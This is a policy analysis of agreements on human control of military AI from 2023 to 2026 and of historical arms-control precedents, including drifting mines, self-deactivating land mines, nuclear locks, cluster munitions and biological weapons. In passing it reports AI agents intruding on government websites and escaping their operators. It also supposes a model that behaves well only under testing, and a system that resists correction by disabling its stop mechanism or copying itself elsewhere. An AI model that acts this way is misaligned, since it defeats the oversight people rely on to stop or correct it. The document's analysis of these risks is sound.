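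### What the agreements cover

From 2023 to 2026, governments issued declarations, held votes and reached understandings on human control of military AI. None of these is a treaty, and none restricts which AI systems anyone may train.

| Date | Item | Who supports it | Legal force | Level of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | More than 50 states, but neither China nor Russia | Political pledge | Internal safeguards |
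| November 2024 | Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons | United States and China | Political statement | Use limit |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | 118 states | Recommendation | Call for a use limit |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | 167 states | Recommendation | Confidence-building measure |
| December 2025 and October 2026 | UN resolutions on autonomous weapons | 164 and 163 states | Recommendations | Steps towards a use limit |
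| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Not binding | Confidence-building measures |
| November 2026 | Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons | Parties to the weapons convention, by consensus | Mandate for talks | Possible use limit |
| November 2026 | Trump-Xi understanding on military decisions | United States and China, by the American account | Spoken, with no joint text | Use limit |
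| Planned | Exchange on testing models before release | United States and China | None | Confidence-building measure |

### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. States that endorse it say they will train the people who use military AI, test systems for well-defined uses, and have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences. They also say they will keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

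Most of this closely resembles the Pentagon's own rules and principles. The declaration spreads American-style internal safeguards to other countries, and each country applies them to itself. It provides no inspectors, and a government can withdraw its endorsement at any time. Like NATO's principles, it mainly shows that many armed forces can agree on wording to describe a controllable system.

The February version also asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The United States dropped this request from the revised text, although it had made the same commitment with Britain and France at a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that endorse the declaration today therefore make no specific commitment about nuclear weapons.

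### Votes at the United Nations

A draft resolution on disarmament goes to the General Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly. The result is a recommendation that does not bind member states, even where it is worded as a demand. The votes are still informative because they record governments' positions on roughly the same subjects year after year. In this table, the states that voted against include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

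| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | India, Russia |
| Military AI, committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
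| AI in nuclear command, Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The American position has changed most. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia opposed the resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against its successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, although the new text did little more than arrange informal exchanges in Geneva. American commanders needed controllable systems just as much in 2025 as in 2024, so the armed forces' interest in control evidently did not settle the vote. Between the two votes, a new administration had taken office with a lower opinion of international rules.

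China's voting record is milder. It abstained on autonomous weapons resolutions in 2023 and 2025, and it neither opposed nor abstained on the military AI resolutions of 2024 and 2025. It was not among the nine states that voted against the resolution on nuclear command.

A vote against the resolution on nuclear command is poor evidence that a government would let a machine start a nuclear war. Britain, France and the United States voted against it although they had already promised to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. The resolution covered much more than the decision to launch. It called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. These systems include the radars,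 satellites and data links that inform a decision.

The narrower principle has more support than the vote suggests. India, another nuclear power, told the Assembly's disarmament debate on 19 October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Nuclear powers give up little by accepting this principle, since their leaders do not want to delegate the decision to launch. They are more reluctant to accept outside rules on early warning and planning software, where AI could save valuable minutes.

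### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. The review conference of December 2021 agreed only to ten days of further discussion in 2022. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel chiefly responsible for preventing talks on binding rules.

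The next review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, achieved more. The expert group had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference gave the group two years to develop that instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

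Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In diplomacy, a mandate to negotiate implies that governments intend to conclude an agreement, so the change lets a government take part for two years and then decline to be bound by the text.

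Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to heed the 163 states that had called for negotiations a month earlier, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

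The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, along with any that target people directly. Of its proposals, commanders might accept the ban on unpredictable weapons most easily, because few officers want a weapon whose behaviour they can't foresee. An agreement would still have to set a limit on unpredictability, and the Pentagon has avoided setting a numerical one even for its own weapons.

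The talks are also limited in scope. Like the Pentagon's directive, they cover drones that hunt tanks but probably not a language model used to plan a campaign or draft a target list. A binding protocol could therefore restrict those drones without restricting the development of frontier models.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Financial reported that they were not believed to have discussed who decides on nuclear use. Biden and Xi addressed that question in Lima in November. According to the White House, they committed to human control over nuclear use and stressed that military AI should be developed "in a prudent and responsible manner". A Chinese summary also included the nuclear commitment. The statement did not define human control, and neither government offered a way to check the other's command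 system.

Two years later, the Trump administration took up the subject, calling it "super intelligence". Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After the summit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November.

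The two governments described the result differently. The Chinese account affirmed that AI must remain under human control, and Xi said at the White House that both countries had the ability and responsibility to ensure this. The American fact sheet described the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Before the meeting, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

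#### How an incident channel could help

The channel makes most sense for an accident that looks like an attack. During 2026, OpenAI's agents intruded on an Australian government portal and several US government websites, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* recalled. If a Chinese company's agents did the same to an American naval network during a crisis over Taiwan, US officers would see an intrusion coming from China and might conclude that the PLA was preparing to attack. Beijing could quickly call to tell them that the agents had escaped their operators and that the company was shutting them down.

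The Americans would also have to believe the call, since a government could use the same story to hide a real attack. Suppose that 10 of 100 intrusions are accidents. Beijing reports all 10, but also claims that 18 of the 90 deliberate intrusions were accidents. Washington then receives 28 reports, of which 10 are true, so a report raises the chance that an intrusion was an accident from 10 to 36 per cent. If Beijing made only two false reports, the chance would rise to 83 per cent. Such a channel becomes useful as each side builds a record of honest calls.

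The caller also has to learn of the accident in time, and the company will probably notice it first. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would give American contractors up to 72 hours to report a national security incident to the Pentagon, but two navies in a confrontation might have less than an hour.

The two governments have not said publicly which events would justify a call or what information the caller would have to give. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out both gaps after the September summit. When Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, the details were still undecided, though Veja expected them within days.

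#### Testing models before release

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share their methods for checking advanced models before companies release them and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

This exchange comes closer to the development of frontier models than anything else the two governments have discussed. It resembles Imbrie and Kania's proposal that experts from rival countries discuss testing methods. If engineers learned from one another how to detect a model that behaves well only during tests, both countries would be safer.

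Sharing tests remains a confidence-building measure, because it does not oblige anyone to run them or to hold back a model that fails. Like the Pentagon's tests before fielding, these tests would also come after the main training run. Even if both governments required models to pass them before release, each could still train any model it wanted.

Imbrie and Kania's worry about helping a competitor also applies here, so the two sides could start by discussing less sensitive matters, such as which dangerous abilities to test for, before either shares the tests themselves.

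#### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. In a television interview the next day, Bessent described their understanding on military AI in three phrases that differ in scope.

Bessent's broadest version was that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Read strictly, this might rule out the tank hunter, though a lenient reader could answer that the soldier who launched it was involved. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which would not cover small strikes. His narrowest version was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

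Neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A general who approves a campaign would satisfy the narrowest version of the promise, even if software chose every target afterwards. Few governments would start a major operation without such approval, so this version would change almost nothing. Under the broadest version, both armed forces might have to redesign weapons they are already developing.

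The understanding also appeared in no written statement after the talks, VOA reports. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi's call covers all AI, civilian and military, but it doesn't commit either country to a rule about military operations. The military understanding therefore rests on one American official's account, and Beijing could later deny having promised anything so specific.

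Trump met Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin together on the same trip, but Bessent named only Trump and Xi as parties to the understanding.

The interviewer asked him how the United States could agree to limits with China and also win the race for AI. He replied that these were two "very different" things (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He argued that the United States had to stay ahead because AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. He said the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

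That remark matters to anyone who hopes to base a training limit on military interests. Bessent accepted that people must control military AI but drew no conclusion from this about how capable AI should become. He treated more capable American models as a means of defence. A government that reasons this way can keep signing limits on how AI is used without coming closer to a limit on training.

Trump was somewhat more open to regulation. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. In Shenzhen he also said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

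The United States already limits what China can train by restricting its access to advanced chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting computing power abroad, and the Chinese government objected. The United States accepts no equivalent limit on its own companies. Chip controls may slow Chinese training, but they are part of the competition that Bessent wanted to keep separate from the understanding.

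### Is any of this arms control?

War on the Rocks treats the September dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures and doubts that real arms control is within reach. The two measures would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. AI is also hard to limit because it has so many civilian uses, cheating would be difficult to detect, and nobody yet knows how large the military advantage will be.

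The Shenzhen understanding goes a little further, since it at least nominally restricts what armed forces may do. But it has the same weaknesses, and because nobody can check compliance, it depends entirely on each government's own interest in keeping to it. That interest may be enough for nuclear launch, which no leader wants to hand to a machine. It is much less reassuring for fast battlefield decisions, where an army could gain an advantage by cheating.

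CNAS argued in 2021 that confidence-building measures could rest on all countries' interest in preventing inadvertent war. War on the Rocks mentions a false intelligence report, generated by AI, that nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. It also cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tended to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. In these examples, one side's faulty software endangers the other, so both have an interest in restraint. But the faults are errors of fact and judgement, and none of the systems resisted its operators. The examples therefore support cooperation on reliability better than they support a ban on AI that might escape control.

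Cold War precedents are somewhat encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. A simple channel can therefore take on new functions over decades. Such arrangements can also be easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

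Non-binding measures have a practical advantage in Washington because they don't need approval from Congress, as Lawfare notes. Their supporters also expect officials to learn from the talks. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* suggests that governments discuss how much human oversight AI-enabled systems need to avoid unintended escalation. In such a discussion, governments could define a phrase like "major military operation". They might then be able to write a use limit that both armies understand in the same way, which is necessary for checking whether they obey it.

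In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren make the most detailed proposal, a standing dialogue that draws on the experience of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren think the two countries can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and each side sees some practical value in attending.

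The maritime talks also show that a political dispute can halt military dialogue. China cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Officers went those 20 months without a forum for discussing dangerous encounters, at a time when relations had worsened and such encounters had become riskier.

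## When has military distrust of a weapon led to binding limits?

For more than a century, armed forces have dealt with weapons that nobody could fully control once they were in use. Drifting sea mines, land mines, nuclear weapons in allied hands, cluster munitions and biological agents all worried the people responsible for them. Governments usually responded by improving the fuse, adding a lock or setting a maximum failure rate. Many also agreed by treaty to stop developing anti-personnel land mines and cluster munitions, but the United States, China and Russia did not join those treaties. All three joined the ban on developing biological weapons, for reasons that went well beyond the risk of losing control.

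Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the success of arms control depends partly on how a weapon's military value compares with its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing and the danger of setting off a war. An agreement also has a better chance if its terms are clear, states can check one another's compliance, and only a few countries need to join. Uncontrollability ought to make an agreement more likely, because it makes a weapon both more horrible and less useful to its owner. If military distrust can produce binding limits, these five weapons are a good place to look for them.

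### Drifting mines, 1907

A contact mine explodes when a ship's hull touches it, regardless of the ship's nationality. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904-05, both navies laid mines off the Chinese and Korean coasts. Many broke loose and kept sinking fishing boats and merchant ships after the war ended. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation reported several hundred deaths.

Britain wanted to ban unanchored mines altogether. It had the world's largest fleet, and mines gave weaker navies a cheap way to sink battleships, so its position was not purely humanitarian. Germany was among the states that resisted strict limits. In the preamble to the eighth Hague convention, whose text the U.S. State Department publishes, governments conceded that they could not forbid contact mines and would only regulate them. They agreed on three design rules:

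- an unanchored mine must become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it;
- an anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose;
- a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

The rule let mines stay live for an hour, so a retreating fleet could still drop them in front of its pursuers. In a current of two knots, a mine drifts less than four kilometres in an hour but more than 600 in a week. The rule therefore removed most of the danger to other ships with little loss of military usefulness.

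The rest of the convention was weaker. Navies whose mines fell short of the standard had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention banned mining an enemy's coast solely to stop merchant ships, but an admiral could always claim another purpose. It also applied only if every country in a war had joined it. Russia never did, so the convention did not strictly bind anyone in the First World War, when navies laid more than 200,000 mines.

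The parties had promised to reopen the question before the convention's first seven years ended. That period began on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), so it ended during the First World War. The next peace conference never met. China, whose sailors had suffered so much, joined only in May 1917, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907).

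The convention is still in force, but it has not strictly applied to any war since 1907, according to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*. It does not cover modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. Its main effect has been on customary law, the unwritten rules that come from what states generally do and accept as binding.

### Land mines that switch themselves off, 1996

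Soldiers have their own reasons to dislike a land mine that stays live. A minefield that stops an enemy attack may block a counterattack a few days later, and nobody knows exactly where the mines are if aircraft or artillery scattered them. By the 1990s the United States had scatterable mines that blew themselves up after a few hours or days.

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) legally requires some anti-personnel mines to have two separate mechanisms for disabling themselves. It is part of the same weapons convention under which diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons. The first mechanism destroys the mine, and no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The second is a backup that makes the mine inoperable by irreversibly exhausting a component, such as a battery. With both mechanisms, no more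 than 1 mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves in the first month, but no more than 10 may be live after four months. Suppose that the 1,000 never self-destruct and that the two mechanisms fail independently. The backup may then fail in only 1 per cent of the mines that remain:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The Pentagon has declined to set any such number for autonomous weapons. Governments could agree on one for mines because engineers can test whether a design meets it. By the same calculation as for the tank-hunting drone, if engineers tested 2,995 mines and found none live after 120 days, they could be 95 per cent confident that the design met the standard. They also understand how batteries run down, so they don't have to rely on trials alone.

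The standard covers all anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery deliver. It covers hand-laid ones only outside areas that soldiers mark, fence and watch. An army may therefore keep a long-lived minefield if people supervise it, and may stop supervising it only if enemy action forces the army out. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the standard applies only "to the extent feasible".

Governments could also delay applying the standard to older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. Belarus made a declaration under this clause in 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The parties meet every year, exchange reports and consult one another about problems, but they have no inspectors.

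The United States, China and Russia all joined. This is the best of the five precedents for the argument about AI, because rivals accepted a binding, numerical standard for a weapon that nobody controls once it is in the ground. But the standard limits only how long a mine stays dangerous, and each country may still make as many as it likes.

Campaigners who wanted stricter limits negotiated a treaty in Ottawa in 1997 that bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that switch themselves off. None of the three powers joined it. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, moved to leave the Ottawa treaty while remaining parties to the 1996 protocol. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules allowing some uses, partly because they are simple. But the Ottawa ban, though simpler than the protocol, attracted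 fewer of the major military powers and lost members when the threat grew.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

By the early 1960s the United States had stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some for use by its NATO allies. President John F. Kennedy stopped sending more until plans to put locks on the weapons were under way, according to the National Security Archive. His officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that "a psychotic" might try to fire one. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks, says the original motive was control over allies.

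Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four possible aims, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. to stop a single deranged person from using a weapon;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
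4. to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Existing safeguards partly met the first aim, but nobody could fully meet the last aim until engineers built a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

The main device was an electromechanical lock, built into the bomb or warhead, that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. On bombs that could not readily take this lock, technicians would fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, without which the bomb could not be armed. Bellovin explains in a mailing-list post, *The secret code is 00000000*, that a permissive action link is part of the weapon itself, so the barriers that protect the weapon against tampering also protect the link. A control on the missile or aircraft does not have that protection. His slides quote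 a weapons designer who compared bypassing the lock to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the widest of Wiesner's five options, which covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. Wiesner estimated the cost at $23.4 million and expected technicians to finish by August 1964.

Military leaders were less enthusiastic about the locks. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise, and each safeguard against unauthorised use is one more thing that can fail in a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and thought the weapons in Europe were safe enough. Wiesner replied that the locks were too simple to make the weapons less reliable. He added that any level of command could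 hold the number that opened them. In an emergency, the American custodian in the field could have it, making the weapons as ready as they were without locks. The same lock could therefore keep control in Washington or leave it with a junior officer, depending on who held the number. For the Minuteman missiles based in the United States, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until a feasibility study was complete.

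In this case, therefore, the push for tighter control came mainly from civilians, while generals wanted to keep the weapons ready to fire. That complicates the premise that armed forces need controllable systems, because a commander may fear a weapon's failure to fire more than its misuse.

#### Sharing the idea with rivals

The United States also had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons, because Americans would be the likely victims of an unauthorised Soviet launch. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech intended partly for a Soviet audience. Neither government had to sign an agreement or give up any warheads.

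Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied why the United States helped some nuclear rivals with safety but not others. He argues that the technology matters as well as good political relations. An official can explain the basic idea of a coded lock in a speech. A more sophisticated lock is closely tied to the warhead's design, so useful help requires engineers to work together for a long time and risks revealing secrets. Such help depends on scientists who already know and trust one another. American and Russian weapons scientists built those ties in the 1990s, but the United States turned China down when it showed interest in the locks that same decade.

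China did receive other help. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the United States and China cooperated on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and security, and that China was a latecomer eager to learn. The two countries jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

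Ding's distinction is useful for the planned US-China exchange on testing AI models. Officials could explain in a meeting that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But showing a rival's engineers how to detect this in a particular model might reveal part of how the model works, and the US and China have few of the personal ties that made such exchanges possible between the US and Russia.

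### Cluster munitions and the 1 per cent rule

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters many bomblets. Those that fail to explode, called duds, lie on the ground and may go off when someone touches them. In the 1991 Gulf War, duds from American munitions killed and injured American soldiers as they advanced. Officers therefore had military reasons to want fewer duds, apart from the harm to civilians.

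A launcher firing a full load of 12 American M26 rockets scatters 7,728 bomblets. At the often cited dud rate of 16 per cent, about 1,240 of them remain unexploded on the ground. A rate of 1 per cent would leave about 77.

In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy under which, after 2018, American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their armed bomblets unexploded across the full range of intended conditions of use. Until then, a combatant commander had to approve the use of any cluster munition with a higher failure rate. Gates signed the policy weeks after more than 100 countries had agreed on the text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the United States refused to join. The Pentagon held that these were legitimate weapons with a clear military use, so the right response was to make them more reliable.

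Engineers developed a new rocket that replaced the bomblets with solid metal fragments, which cannot become duds. But as the deadline approached, the Pentagon did not have enough replacements for its whole stockpile, and officials wanted the old weapons available for a possible war in Korea. On 30 November 2017, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the deadline without setting a new one. Commanders could keep approving the use of existing stocks until better weapons replaced them. Newly bought munitions still had to meet a stricter standard.

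The rule failed before its main requirement took effect. The Pentagon had not decided that duds were acceptable, but it chose to keep an unreliable weapon rather than accept a smaller arsenal. Because the policy was an internal safeguard, the Pentagon could change it with another memorandum. Congress had separately restricted exports of munitions with a dud rate above 1 per cent, but President Joe Biden used a waiver in 2023 to send older shells to Ukraine.

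Even the treaty that bans cluster munitions leaves armies free to build more discriminating alternatives to the unreliable weapons it prohibits. It does not count a weapon as a cluster munition if it holds fewer than ten bomblets and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and strike a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself.

### Biological weapons

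Biological weapons are the closest precedent for what AI safety advocates want, because the major powers all joined a ban on developing them after concerns arose that their effects could not be controlled. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. The United States would dispose of its stocks and limit its biological research to defence, such as vaccines.

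A general would recognise that biological weapons are hard to control. They may take days to make anyone ill, sunlight and wind affect how much of the agent survives and where it goes, and an infectious disease may spread back to the army that released it. American weapons designers had reduced this last danger by relying mostly on agents that do not pass easily from person to person, such as anthrax, so Nixon's description fitted biological weapons as a class better than it fitted much of his own arsenal.

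Other reasons mattered at least as much. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and did not need germ weapons for that. Germ weapons were also fairly cheap, so their spread might have given weaker countries a means of mass killing that only the richest states then had. A superpower therefore had good reason to discourage everyone from exploring them. Germ weapons had low military value mainly in comparison with the alternatives, since American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that they could work over very large areas. The Joint Chiefs were the most reluctant to give up an offensive option, so here too the pressure for restraint came largely from civilians.

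Governments opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in April 1972. Its members may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire weapons to deliver biological agents, or the agents themselves in types or quantities with no peaceful or protective justification. The ban therefore applies well before anyone fields a weapon, but the convention provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

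The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, and within a few years of signing it had built up a large secret weapons programme, much of it under a civilian cover organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, said that Soviet planners intended contagious diseases such as smallpox and plague for distant targets.

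If Alibek was right, a major military power deliberately chose the least controllable agents available. Its planners evidently thought that distance and vaccines would protect their own side and that the enemy would bear the harm, so distrust of the weapon did not restrain them.

Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The ban has still had considerable success, since no government openly claims a right to germ weapons. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) counts the modern biological and chemical bans among the most successful arms control agreements, though it acknowledges that both have had violators.

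### How the cases compare

For a physical weapon, the nearest equivalent of a training limit is a ban on development. Of the measures in this table, only the Biological Weapons Convention includes such a ban. The Ottawa treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions also ban development, but the United States, China and Russia have joined neither.

| Case | Defect | Level of restraint | Binding? | Did it last? |
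|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting mines, 1907 | Stay live after the crew loses control of them | Use limit, through a design rule | Yes, but only if all belligerents had joined | Still in force, but never strictly applicable in a war |
| Land mines, 1996 | Stay live after the army has finished with them | Use limit, through permitted failure rates | Yes, without inspectors | Yes |
| Nuclear locks, from 1962 | Unauthorised people could use the weapon | Internal safeguard, with the idea shared with a rival | No, apart from the president's order | Yes |
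| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Duds injure civilians and friendly troops | Internal safeguard | No, a policy the Pentagon could change | No, cancelled in 2017 |
| Biological weapons, 1969 and 1972 | Effects are hard to predict and may spread | Internal safeguard, then a development ban | Yes, without inspectors | The treaty did, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |

These five cases suggest that armed forces respond to an uncontrollable weapon mainly by trying to fix it. Both mine agreements left mines in service and regulated when they had to become harmless, and the warhead locks left every warhead in place. Because the cases were chosen for involving problems of control, they cannot show how often efforts to limit such weapons succeed.

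Whether a measure was legally binding does not explain whether it lasted. The nuclear locks began as an internal order and survived, while the Soviet Union broke a binding treaty almost at once. Lamberth and Scharre likewise find that an agreement's legal status makes little difference to its success. They think states comply mostly because they fear a rival will answer a violation in kind. That fear had little to do with the locks, which each side wanted on its own weapons anyway. Nor could it deter a Soviet programme that the other side had not discovered.

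Military value explains more. Navies lost little by giving up mines that drift for weeks, but the Pentagon abandoned the 1 per cent rule, which would have taken away most of a stockpile. Lamberth and Scharre make the same point by comparing nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but governments have banned chemical weapons because they can more easily do without them.

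### Can engineers repair an AI system as they repaired a mine?

Mines stayed live too long. The engineers who worked on them understood exactly that problem, so they added a timer and a battery that would run out. Nothing in the mine kept the battery charged, and mines from the same production line failed in much the same way.

Some military AI may allow a similar repair. For certain classes of AI problem, it is becoming possible to prove that a system will never falter under standard operating conditions, according to an article on nuclear command systems from The Republic of Agora (2025). Such a proof requires a precise statement of correct behaviour and of the conditions in which it must hold. An engineer might write that statement for software that keeps a drone inside its search area, but nobody knows how to write one that covers everything a general-purpose model may do.

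Companies that build advanced general-purpose models generally treat control as a problem they can solve through better training, monitoring and tests. Aguirre thinks they will fail with superintelligence on their present course, though no superintelligence exists on which to test either view. A system that resisted correction might disable the equivalent of the timer. Cutting off its electricity would be as final as a dead battery only if the system had not already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

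If the optimists are right, the history of mines is a good guide to what armed forces will want from AI. They will ask for a tested way to stop it and an acceptable failure rate, and they may even accept a treaty that requires both. They will have no reason to support a limit on training, because they will expect the defect to be fixed without having to give up the weapon.

If the pessimists are right, the biological ban becomes the closer precedent, but AI lacks one of the conditions that made the ban acceptable. Nixon gave up weapons the United States did not need. Governments today see AI as a source of military advantage, which puts it nearer to nuclear weapons on Lamberth and Scharre's scale. A system certain to escape has no military value for anyone, however capable it is, but governments would have to believe this before they built the system. A government that considers escape merely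 possible may reason as the Soviet planners apparently did, and expect to manage the danger at home while threatening its enemy.

The locks are only partly useful as a model for AI, because all four of Wiesner's aims concerned people: someone deranged, an ally, a disobedient unit or a thief. A similar lock could keep thieves away from a model's weights or stop a junior officer from launching a swarm of drones, but it would not help with a system that an authorised person had switched on and could no longer correct.

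The wording of the biological ban would also be hard to apply to AI. Scientists may grow a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine, so the convention forbids agents that have no peaceful justification rather than listing specific microbes. Nearly every large AI model has a peaceful justification, so a rule based on purpose would allow almost all of them. A training limit would have to set a threshold for capability or computing power instead, and states would need a way to verify compliance.

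Lamberth and Scharre note that governments sometimes find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces depend on it, as they did with blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed. Armies already use AI to choose targets, but none relies on superintelligence, so an early agreement to restrain it may be easier to reach.

They also suggest that states struggle to keep rules they might break by accident. Britain and Germany began the Second World War by sparing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers missed their targets and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A ban on uncontrollable AI would be especially vulnerable to such mistakes, because a laboratory could break it by training a model that turned out to be harder to control than its engineers had predicted.

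## Does a shared fear of losing control make rivals slow down?

Fear of losing control can lead two rivals to hold back, but only if each thinks the danger is large compared with what it would gain by getting ahead. A small example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, uses invented numbers to show how large the danger has to be.

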